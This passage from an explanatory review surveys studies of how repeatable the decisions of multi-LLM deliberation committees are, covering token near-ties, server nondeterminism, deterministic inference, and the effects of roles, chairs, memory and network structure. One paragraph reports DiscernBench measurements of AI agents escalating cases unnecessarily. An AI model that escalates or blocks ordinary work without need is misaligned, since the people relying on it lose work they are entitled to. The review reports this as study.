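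However, ordinary rounding does act at the same weak points. Du and colleagues gave 100 maths problems to TinyLlama, a very small model, in both bfloat16 and float16, and 59 of the outputs differed between the two formats. At the tokens where those outputs first diverged, the median margin between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were tied in bfloat16. At matched tokens in the outputs that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. Rounding errors built up throughout the model in both groups, but they changed the text only where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

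### Testing the direction and the choice of tokens

According to the formula, the direction of a push should matter as well as its size. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai calculated the gradient at selected tokens and pushed the model in both directions along it. Pushes that reduced the margin changed the text in 43.3% of 360 trials, while equally large pushes that increased it changed the text in 2.5%. Those few changes may have occurred because a strong push can lift a third token above the first two.

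This is the result expected from the calculus, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai present it as a check on the mechanism. It also helps explain the main experiment, where the pushes that changed the text had a median alignment of 0.0138 with the margin-reducing direction, compared with about zero for the others. An alignment that small is typical of a random direction that happens to point the right way. A score combining alignment, size and margin had a correlation of only 0.31 with whether the text changed, so it can serve as a warning sign but does not reliably predict changes.

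The 5,120 low-margin trials come from ten tokens and the 2,560 high-margin trials from five, all in five messages, so the trials are less independent than they look. Pushing the same token hundreds of times reveals little about other tokens. The 95% interval of 10.9% to 12.7% for the low-margin rate therefore describes only this set of trials, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, and other messages could have quite different rates.

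The comparison between low and high margins is much sturdier than the rate. Low-margin tokens were more sensitive in all five messages, and in all ten messages of a follow-up experiment on five other policy scenarios. If margin made no difference, the chance of the same result in 15 independent messages would be about one in 33,000. Three other follow-ups pointed the same way:

| Test | Low-margin trials in which the text changed | High-margin trials in which the text changed |
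|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |
| Words and numbers only | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
| Five other policy scenarios | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.2%) |
| Smaller model (3 billion parameters) | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |
| Members called Agent 1 to Agent 5 | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.3%) |

The contrast held when the experimenters used only words and numbers from the first 30 tokens of each message. This answers the objection that the high-margin group was stable only because it contained many punctuation and fixed formatting tokens, which a model may choose with near certainty. In these trials, 63% of the changes replaced the original token with the model's second choice.

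The follow-ups used different messages and tokens, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Neutral names produced the lowest rate, but that doesn't show that names make a committee less stable. In the follow-ups, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested only whether the text changed nearby. They didn't repeat the gradient test or continue the discussions to a decision.

### From a changed token to a changed decision

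A changed token can be harmless, as when "however" replaces "but". To see how a change affects the rest of the discussion, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai restored the committee to its state just before a selected message, applied the push, added the altered message to the shared transcript and let the committee continue to round 20.

The 16 continuations without a push reproduced every later message and the final state exactly. Pushes at high-margin tokens typically left the later preferences unchanged, as did random pushes that had not changed the text.

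Of the 15 continuations that began with a changed low-margin token, four led to a change of preference or decision, including three with a different final decision. The median area under the preference-distance curve was 0.121, so preferences differed at least slightly from the original in eight or more of the 15 runs, and the four changes must have met a stricter standard. The largest area was 0.810, equivalent to a constant gap of about 0.05 over 16 rounds.

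One altered token can therefore reverse a committee's recommendation even when the file, instructions and computer stay the same, although three reversals in a selected set don't show how often this happens. Random perturbations could also spread through the discussion if they changed the text in a comparable way. The margin affects whether a token changes, but the later effect depends on how the other members use the new text.

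Single models can also change their text without changing their results. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on a set of programming tasks, the two number formats gave identical text on only 26.2% of the tasks, but the resulting programs had the same outcome on 97.6%. On maths problems, the change of format switched 19% of the final answers between right and wrong. How often different text leads to a different result depends heavily on the task. For a choice between balanced policies, there is no test suite that two differently written answers can both pass.

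### The missing test of one model writing alone

Neither experiment shows that a committee's fragility comes from discussion between its members. Jaca and colleagues found that a single model's text also diverges after a tiny change. The length of the text alone may account for much of the fragility. Du and colleagues found near-ties, with margins below 0.001, at 0.7% to 1.4% of the tokens in their tests. If each of the committee's 100 messages had 150 tokens and the same share of near-ties, one discussion would contain about 100 to 200 of them. Even if each had only a 4% chance of changing, the chance that 100 of them all stayed the same would be less than 2%. The same calculation applies to a single model writing 15,000 tokens.

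Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not compare the committee with a single model that writes for as long, with the same file, the same number of revisions and the same amount of earlier text to read. They list this comparison among the next steps, together with a version in which the members never see each other's messages. If the single model changed its recommendation as often as the committee, the exchange of messages would not be adding to the instability. The committee might change its recommendation less often than the single model, because members who keep their original view can bring the discussion back to it.

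Some related experiments compare interaction with solitary work, but none measures how often rewording changes the final decision. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares how models change their answers in debate and in solitary reflection. The test stops a model before it has written any reasoning and makes it answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changed answers in debate already appeared at that point, compared with 22.3% in solitary reflection. In many cases, reading a peer's message apparently changed the answer directly, before the model wrote any reasoning. If so, a small difference in one member's message could change another member's answer without going through any argument that might correct it.

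*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with isolated self-correction, in which each model revises its own answer without reading the others. On 100 questions, a team of Ministral models reached the right answer through self-correction but not through debate. In the first round, at least one of the ten debaters had been right on 96% of these questions, and a majority had been right on 56%. Reading each other's messages can therefore overturn a correct majority that the members would have kept, or regained, by working alone. Because debate failed on all 100 questions, these figures don't show how often debate does harm.

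A third comparison controls for the extra text. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, let two copies of GPT-2 exchange messages for 200 rounds and used a program to sort their outputs into categories. In one set of runs, one copy read the other's messages, but the other did not read its messages. At a temperature of 0.01, one category made up about 25% of the reading copy's output, compared with about 4% of what either copy wrote alone.

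When the reader was given more of its own earlier text, the share of its output in that category exceeded the sender's by only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 20.7 points when it read live messages. The difference was similar, at 22.1 points, when it read messages recorded in advance from a third copy. For these models, the source of the text mattered more than the amount, and the effect did not depend on two-way feedback.

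GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for a modern committee member. The version that Li and colleagues used has 124 million parameters and no training in following instructions, and it often failed to produce a usable reply. The categories describe types of output, not decisions. Still, an experiment on a policy committee could use almost the same design, giving a member its colleagues' arguments in some runs and an equal amount of its own writing in others.

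The age of the model also limits the exact-replay experiments. Both use Qwen2.5, and nobody appears to have published a replication on a newer model. Newer models may have fewer near-ties on easy questions, or may be better at recognizing two wordings as the same case. But they tend to write much longer reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more tokens at which to change the output. The experiments on Qwen2.5 can't show which effect is larger.

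## Repeated runs of committees on commercial AI services

A county is unlikely to set up the controlled computer that exact replay requires. It would more likely send its flood file to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers handle many customers' requests at once. Reruns on those servers can differ even at temperature 0, partly because of how chips add numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

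To score the possible next tokens, a model adds up long lists of numbers. Chips store each number with only a few digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

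Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes because a chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times. Its reason is that no step in generating text requires the order of addition to depend on which processor finishes first. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result each time.

The order of the additions changes because the server also handles other customers' requests. It saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. It may split each long sum among several processors to keep them all busy when the batch is small, but give each sum to a single processor when the batch is large. These two methods add the numbers in different orders. The server would return the same output if it received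 exactly the same set of requests again, but customers can't control what others send.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, describe another source of variation. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed. How a server groups the additions also depends on how much of a prompt it reuses and how much it processes at once. This probably matters for committees, because their members reread the same file in every round.

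As in the exact-replay experiments, rounding changes the text mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

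Both birthplaces are correct, so that first difference was harmless. But rounding can also change the final answer. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). A full committee discussion has 100 messages in which this could happen.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if, with the model and computer set-up fixed, two requests with the same prompt and seed (the starting point for the random draws) must produce exactly the same scores at every token, whatever else the server is doing. The definition doesn't require temperature 0, so a run at temperature 1 with a fixed seed would be repeatable too.

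Thinking Machines published a fix in September 2025 that makes every operation add its numbers in the same order for any batch size. With the fix, all 1,000 Feynman answers matched, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models on one's own servers. vLLM, a similar program, now has one too.

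Later tests found larger slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the slower operations can cut a server's text output by up to 74%. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output slowed the whole batch by 56%, including requests from customers who had not asked for it. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as normal service, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times.

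Their own system, Detent, takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast routines already add in a fixed order, and the variation arises when the software switches between routines as the load changes. Detent therefore fixes the choice of routine before the service starts. The guarantee holds only while the operator keeps those settings.

A deterministic mode may also fail on some models. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four produced identical scores in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches, even when only the batch changed. These mismatches don't always change the text, but they mean that the text is not guaranteed to be identical. Their own program, Vosti, comes with a formal proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than SGLang's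 mode.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do not guarantee identical responses to repeated requests. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and supplies a code that changes when it reconfigures its servers, which may happen a few times a year. According to a user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked the setting for removal from one interface and left it out of a newer one. Microsoft offers a similar setting and warns that responses, especially long ones, can still vary when the seed and the code both match. Anthropic says that its results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

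Cohere, another AI company, goes further and says the same seed will produce the same tokens, although model updates may change the output. Its published example is a request for one random word, which is a much easier test than a 100-message discussion. A county that needs exact replay would therefore do better to run an open model itself, in a deterministic mode it has tested with that model.

### Twenty reruns of the same committee

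The most detailed data on repeated committee runs come from the first version of the Shimao study, *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (2026). Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim ran five-member committees on commercial services, and most of the committees had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each run lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers aimed for 20 runs under each set of conditions. After the last round, each member cast a private ballot, and another model call counted the votes.

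Shimao and colleagues first sent a single prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times at temperature 0. Both the text and the stated preferences varied in about 40% to 50% of trials. They describe the committee as an amplifier of infinitesimally small server noise. But these tiny rounding errors have already changed a member's stated opinion by the end of one call, so some of the amplification happens inside the model, before any discussion.

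They then varied the temperature in one immigration scenario, where the committee had to choose a humanitarian rule, a balanced points system or a rule based on deterrence and verification. In half of the runs, each member had a role, such as chair or defender of individual rights. Each row below gives the results of 20 runs with roles and 20 without.

| Temperature | Flip rate with roles | λ with roles | Flip rate without roles | λ without roles |
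|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.084 | 0% | 0.005 |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 0.088 | 0% | 0.032 |
| 0.0001 | 40% | 0.040 | 0% | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.097 | 0% | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.062 | 0% | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.084 | 5% | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.085 | 0% | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.082 | 0% | 0.016 |

With roles, 73 of the 160 runs departed from the most common decision at their temperature. At temperature 0.2, the flip rate was 55%, so the most common decision won only 45% of the runs and each of the three options must have won at least twice. Without roles, only one run in 160 departed. Both designs were subject to the same kind of server noise, so noise alone can't explain the changed decisions. Shimao and colleagues examined first-round preferences in some of the committees without roles and found that at least three members favoured the same option in every run, so noise had little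 chance of changing the decision.

The flip rate shows no trend with temperature. With only 20 runs per row, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. Across all 12 policy scenarios, with and without roles, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 increased λ in 13 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

This differs from Yagubyan's single judges, which became much steadier at temperature 0. The length of the discussion may explain the difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that temperature 0 only delays the first difference between two runs of a coding agent. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. In a committee, a delay of that length would still put the first difference in the opening message. The other members would then be responding to different text, and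 the temperature may no longer matter much. If so, users of newer models that don't allow temperature 0 lose little repeatability in long discussions.

The results for λ are less informative because it was positive even in committees that never changed their decision, and noisy reruns can make it positive without any amplification. Shimao and colleagues also ran the branching test on five discussions and got a positive result each time, but random sampling alone would produce that result.

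The immigration scenario is also an extreme case, with the highest λ of the 12 scenarios at temperature 0 when committee members had roles and the lowest when they didn't. The supplement gives flip rates for this scenario only, so the 45% figure is an example of how unstable a committee can be and shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Comparing four companies' models

Shimao and colleagues repeated the immigration scenario with committees in which every member used the same company's model. The table gives λ for each, with GPT-4.1-mini for comparison.

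| Model | With roles, temperature 0 | With roles, temperature 0.1 | Without roles, temperature 0 | Without roles, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.048 | −0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.094 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 0.098 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

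With roles at temperature 0, a λ of 0.051 means the average distance between runs grew about 2.4-fold from round 3 to round 20, while 0.106 means it grew sixfold. Runs diverged on all four companies' services, so the divergence is not limited to OpenAI's servers.

The ranking of the companies is much less certain. In the temperature sweep, λ for a single model ranged from 0.040 to 0.097 with no pattern, and most of the differences between companies are no larger than this spread. Claude's fall from 0.048 to −0.008 after a slight rise in temperature also looks like chance. Gemini had the highest value in every column, which is better evidence of a real difference. Grok's figures with roles come from only 16 runs because some runs timed out or hit usage limits.

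Even a reliable ranking by λ would not be enough for the county to choose a service, because the comparison doesn't include flip rates. The county also couldn't use the comparison to distinguish a company with noisier servers from one whose model reacts more strongly to the same noise.

### Six phrasings, each run once

Shimao and colleagues also wrote five new versions of the immigration scenario: a formal one, a conversational one, a legalistic one, one in the passive voice and one with synonyms. They ran the original and each new version once, at temperature 0 with roles. The original and the formal, legalistic and synonym versions led to the humanitarian rule. The conversational and passive versions led to the points system.

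λ across the six phrasings was 0.030, compared with 0.084 for the 20 identical reruns. Shimao and colleagues take this to mean that the changes of wording were smaller disturbances than the server noise. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the reworded runs took place on the same commercial service and so contained server noise as well as differences in wording.

Because λ measures how fast the distance between runs grows rather than how large it is, a lower value could also mean that the reworded runs started further apart. If they were 0.25 apart in round 3 and the identical reruns were 0.10 apart, then at these two slopes the reworded runs would stay further apart until round 20, when both distances would reach about 0.42. Shimao and colleagues would need to compare the distances themselves to settle this.

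The four-to-two split doesn't show that the wording mattered either. If the committee chose one option 55% of the time and another 45%, whatever the wording, six runs would split four to two or more evenly about 77% of the time. Separating the effect of wording from random variation would require running each phrasing repeatedly. Shimao and colleagues describe the split as directional rather than definitive.

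The six versions also may not all have meant the same thing. GPT-4o gave every pair at least 8.5 out of 10 for preserving the meaning, but the conversational version simplified the numbers, which could remove information. The passive version replaced instructions such as "allocate grants" with "grants may be allocated", which could turn an obligation into a permission. These were the two versions that led to the points system. The later experiments with exact replay are better evidence about wording, because they had no server noise and used stricter checks.

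### Steady scores and unsteady decisions

Other studies have repeated runs of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, so small differences can also spread. Bjarnason and colleagues had agents fix 500 software problems. They tested three models with two sets of tools at two temperatures and ran each combination ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. For each combination, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Results still varied at temperature 0, both on the researchers' own computers and on a commercial service.

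Two attempts at the same problem at temperature 0 show how a difference can spread. Their outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the problem.

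As with the AI judges' benchmarks, an agent's total score can be fairly steady even when its results on individual problems vary between runs. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, averaged 34.4% with one set of tools, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An agent with a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, independently in every run, would have a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. The steadiness of DeepSWE-preview's score is therefore little evidence of whether it solves the same problems each time.

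Counting how often each task succeeds is more informative. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) did this in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* for a deployed assistant that answers questions from product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether the assistant found the right page. The table compares their results with Bjarnason and colleagues' results for two of their coding agents.

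| System | Average success | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 5 attempts | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral 2, 5 attempts | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Documentation assistant, 10 attempts | 61.5% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 18.5% |

Gupta and colleagues also compared the answers and found that in about 24% of the pairs of runs, the two answers to the same question were not equivalent. Runs often diverged early, and the most common cause was a difference in the number of searches the assistant started in its first step. In 185 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other on a fact even though the searches were the same.

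Committee scores can hide the same problem. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated the same 100 difficult multiple-choice questions three times and scored 63%, 65% and 54%, a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the committee had an independent 61% chance of getting each question right in every run, the standard deviation would be 4.9 points. The debates were not noticeably steadier than that, though three runs are too few for a precise comparison. On 1,017 maths problems, the same committee's scores ranged only from 58.2% to 59.4%, but scores usually vary less on a larger test.

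The agents most like a policy committee had to reach a judgement from ambiguous evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and decide whether the model would beat a simple historical average. In some datasets, none of the predictors contained information about returns.

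Liu ran 20 of those empty datasets three times each. All three conclusions matched for 80% of the datasets with Claude Opus 5.5, 85% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 70% with GPT-6.1 Terra and 45% with Qwen3-32B, an older open model. The percentages are rough because each dataset counts for five percentage points, but they suggest that recent models can give different answers when the same yes-or-no question is repeated. A choice among three policies allows more ways for the answers to differ.

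Liu's overall rates were much steadier. Terra wrongly reported a useful forecast for 44% of 110 empty datasets in the main experiment and for 41% when Liu repeated the experiment. But when Liu reran Terra on individual datasets, including some with a real signal, two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 20% of the time.

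## Experiments that change a committee's roles, models and memory

A county can't remove the noise on a commercial service's servers, but it can change the committee. It can drop the members' roles, choose one company's model or several, show the members fewer past messages, or skip the discussion. Shimao and colleagues tested all of these changes, mostly by measuring their effect on the divergence slope λ.

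### Roles and mixed models

Their committees with roles had a Chair, whose task was to draw the arguments together, and four members who judged the options in terms of welfare, rights, equity and security respectively.

In a health policy scenario, Shimao and colleagues compared committees with and without these roles. They also compared five copies of GPT-4.1-mini with a mixed committee, in which GPT-4.1 was the Chair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was assigned welfare, Gemini 2.5 Flash rights, Grok-3-mini equity and GPT-4.1-mini security. They ran each of the four designs 19 or 20 times at temperature 0.

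| Committee | λ | Growth in distance between runs, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5-fold |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0-fold |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4-fold |

Roles raised λ when all five members used the same model and lowered it when the models differed. If the effects of adding roles and mixing models were additive, the mixed committee with roles would have had a λ of about 0.127 and almost ninefold growth.

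The differences are less certain than they look in the table. In the earlier temperature tests, λ for a single design varied by more than the effect of roles here. A random walk with no amplification also gives a λ close to that of both committees with roles. Only the mixed committee without roles had a λ well above that level.

At temperature 0, roles raised λ in only six of the 12 scenarios tested by Shimao and colleagues, as one would expect if roles had no consistent effect. These results don't support the paper's description of roles as an important amplifier of instability, at least as a general rule. On these figures, the one-model committee without roles could have been the steadiest of the four designs in at most half of the scenarios, although the paper describes it as usually the steadiest.

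Roles can still matter a great deal on a particular question, as the changed decisions in the immigration scenario showed. Perhaps roles do the most harm when the options set one role against another, as a humanitarian rule and a deterrence rule do, but nobody has tested this. Small changes can also affect a committee without roles. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai showed that altering one token could reverse the recommendation of a committee that had no role instructions.

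### Is it the mixture or the models?

Combining different models may have made the mixed committee less stable (λ = 0.095), but so may the choice of models, because four copies of GPT-4.1-mini were replaced with models that were less stable to begin with. In the comparison of companies on the immigration scenario, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest λ without roles at temperature 0, so replacing it would probably raise λ even if mixing models had no effect of its own.

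The average λ of the five one-model committees was 0.038, so the choice of models may not explain the whole increase. This comparison is rough because those figures come from another scenario and include Grok-3 instead of Grok-3-mini. A fair test would run all five one-model committees on the health scenario and compare the mixed committee with the least stable of them.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) had AI personas debate political questions. It defines stability as the share of committee members who would not prefer to change their final position, given everyone else's. Committees of mixed models scored 0.78 and committees of one model scored 0.94. These scores don't measure repeatability, since a committee could score a perfect 1 and still recommend something different on every run.

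In the same debates, mixed committees scored 0.20 for balance, compared with 0.12 for one-model committees, so a county might lose some balance by using a single model. Balance is higher when disagreement narrows gradually and lower when it collapses in one round or keeps reversing.

### Removing the Chair's mandate

Shimao and colleagues then removed the roles' mandates one at a time. In the health scenario, removing the Chair's mandate reduced λ the most. Removing any other mandate left λ about the same or raised it slightly.

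In the immigration scenario, removing the Chair's mandate cut λ from 0.084 to 0.030, so the distance between runs grew 1.7-fold instead of fourfold. The flip rate fell from 45% to zero. With 20 runs of each design, chance alone would produce a difference in flip rate that large only about 0.1% of the time.

Removing the Chair also raised the median time to a majority from 2 rounds to 16. This may explain why the Chair made the result less repeatable. With a Chair, at least half of the committees had a majority by round 2, when the members had little more than first impressions to go on. A small difference in the opening messages could decide which option the Chair presented as the emerging view, and later rounds could reinforce that view. Without a Chair, the majority formed after many more arguments, and the final decision was always the same. Shimao and colleagues could test this explanation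 by checking how often the option that led in round 2 also won the final vote.

A committee that agrees faster within one run may still reach a different decision in the next. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), a moderator instructed to find common ground brought argumentative members closer together than a neutral moderator did. A single transcript would show a successful discussion, but only further runs could show whether the members always converged on the same view.

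Shimao and colleagues repeated the Chair test in five scenarios, on immigration, health, climate, online speech and AI governance. Removing the mandate lowered λ in all five, but the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero only in immigration and health. If the mandate made no difference, λ would fall in all five by chance about 3% of the time. This is some evidence of a general effect, though the effect could be close to zero in the other three.

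They did not measure whether the committee's decisions were better without the Chair. Two other experiments measured quality after removing a role, and neither found an obvious decline. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests AI agents in institutional settings, including how often they escalate a case unnecessarily. Its committee has specialists in policy, hidden harm and oversight, who advise a final responder. Removing the oversight specialist reduced unnecessary escalation from 41.9% to 22.7% with the model Phi-4, from 23.7% to 20.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7.5% to 0.6% with Llama 3.1-8B, while the overall score stayed fairly stable. Removing the second round of discussion instead had much less effect on the rate with Phi-4 (42.8%) and Llama (7.1%), and raised it to 26.7% with Gemini.

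The second experiment, in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), removed a mediator from discussions between simulated lawmakers. This improved the coverage gap, the study's measure of quality, for all three political parties tested. Neither experiment shows whether the committees also became more repeatable.

### A chair who decides alone

A chair can also make a committee steadier by pushing every case toward the same answer. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spinal surgery department with seven members and gave it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The chair alone made the final decision. The reports on each patient were the same in every run, and only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Each version of the committee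 considered every case three times.

| Chair | Decided to operate now | Cases in which all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column shows how often three runs would agree if the chair ignored the patient and drew each decision at random, in the proportions it used overall:

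chance of full agreement = sum of (share of each decision)³

For the autocratic chair, the chance level is 0.933³ + 0.067³ = 0.81, and its observed agreement was barely higher, at 85%. The chair without a persona had lower agreement, but this was 25 percentage points above its own chance level, so its decisions depended more on the patient.

One case shows that the more consistent chair can repeatedly miss a problem. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his record included both pressure on the spinal cord and a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona recommended surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another and further tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, surgeons performed that operation, but the man's walking continued to deteriorate and he later needed a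 shunt to drain the fluid.

Bai and colleagues recorded how the chair reached its decisions, but they did not grade those decisions or treat what the real surgeons did as the correct answer. The autocratic chair ordered an average of 0.7 tests per run and included a fallback in 40% of its plans, compared with 2.8 tests and 98% for the chair without a persona. Its instructions partly called for this, since they were to decide quickly and keep its plans short.

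These results are compatible with the Chair experiment. A chair can lead the committee in a different direction on each run if the instructions leave the choice open, but not if they give the chair a strong inclination that largely determines the direction. The immigration committee without a Chair might also have had a fixed inclination, since it always chose the same option. The test described earlier, with changes that should alter the answer, would show whether it did.

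### Shorter memories

Shimao and colleagues also had each member read only three earlier arguments instead of 15. This lowered λ in all four scenarios they tested, on AI governance, climate, health and online speech. In a stricter test on immigration and climate, members with roles read only the latest argument, and λ again fell in both scenarios.

Shimao and colleagues conclude that small differences grow partly because members reuse old arguments. In the standard set-up, members can see a stray remark for three rounds, and several of them may repeat it in that time. With a shorter memory, the remark disappears sooner unless a member repeats it at once.

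The tests don't rule out other explanations. A shorter memory also shortens the prompt, so the policy file makes up more of what each member reads, which may keep the member's opinion from changing. Members still saw a table of everyone's current positions, so they could follow the majority without reading the arguments. The tests also measured λ, not the flip rate, so they don't show how many recommendations a shorter memory would keep from changing.

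A member who sees only the last three messages always misses at least one of its four colleagues' latest arguments. If the rights member of the flood committee points out that the buyout would break a legal agreement, a member who speaks several turns later may never read that point. The order of speaking may also matter more, because those three messages come only from the latest speakers. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which viewpoints placed later in the text had more influence on a debate's outcome. Shimao and colleagues did not measure whether members with shorter memories made worse decisions.

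*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested how memory affects agreement in networks of 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, where each copy could interact with three neighbours. Two neighbours at a time chose a letter from a list of ten and earned points if their letters matched. By the end, pairs in well-mixed networks matched 99.6% of the time when they remembered two past interactions, but 85.2% when they remembered ten. Longer memories preserved outdated information and left more competing letters in use.

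Short memories therefore helped these groups to agree, as they may help a policy committee. But the ten letters were interchangeable, so a group that agreed perfectly on one letter could easily settle on another in the next run. The effect of memory on speed depended on the network. Increasing the memory from two to ten cut the time groups took to settle from 926 rounds to about 190 in clustered networks, but raised it from 419 to 615 in well-mixed ones. The same change in a setting may therefore have opposite effects in committees with different structures.

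### Who reads whom

In the standard policy committee, every member can read what every other member writes. Larger systems often restrict this, for example by dividing members into subcommittees. The evidence on whether the arrangement matters is mixed.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another member's view. Using rules fitted to 73,080 such exchanges, Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 and found that the connections between members explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. The models' own tendency to drift toward belief mattered much more, as did the wording of the messages. If each step raises the group's average confidence by b, then:

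average after T steps = the smaller of 1 and (starting average + T × b)

Suppose b is 0.02 and two groups start with confidence levels of 0.40 and 0.50. Both reach full confidence within 30 steps, so the difference between them disappears. Such a group is very stable, but only because its starting opinions don't affect where it ends up. In the simulations, groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

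How members were connected mattered much more when they wanted different outcomes. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, asked groups of 36 models to agree on red or blue. Everyone earned a reward if the group was unanimous, but half would earn more for red and half for blue. When members could send messages to their neighbours, groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agreed in all 30 games on a network built around a few well-connected members, but in only 18 of 30 on a network of tight clusters of four. Without messages, the clustered network never produced agreement.

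Both results can be true. Members who all drift the same way end up at the same position however they are connected, while members with opposing preferences who follow their neighbours can form local majorities that never merge. A policy committee with assigned roles is probably closer to the second case. Five members who all read one another can't form isolated groups, but a large committee with several subcommittees could.

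Small changes to the rules or instructions can matter as much as the network. When Jones and colleagues also let Mistral Large message one neighbour privately, the number of games ending in agreement fell from 28 to 13 out of 30. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), one sentence in the starting instructions changed a group's total reward more than three times as much as the full range of network layouts did. A county would therefore need to retest its committee after even a minor edit to the members' instructions.

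### Voting rules and consensus rules

A committee also needs a rule for ending the discussion. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 20.6% of the debate systems it covers continue until all members agree, and 5.2% give some votes more weight than others.

Kaesberg and colleagues ran their comparison of rules three times, which gives a rough idea of how much each rule's overall score varies between runs. The average standard deviation was lower for consensus rules on four of the six tests and for voting rules on the other two. It ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points for consensus and from 1.6 to 3.5 for voting. Three runs are too few to rank the rules, and because the scores are for whole tests, they don't show how often individual answers changed.

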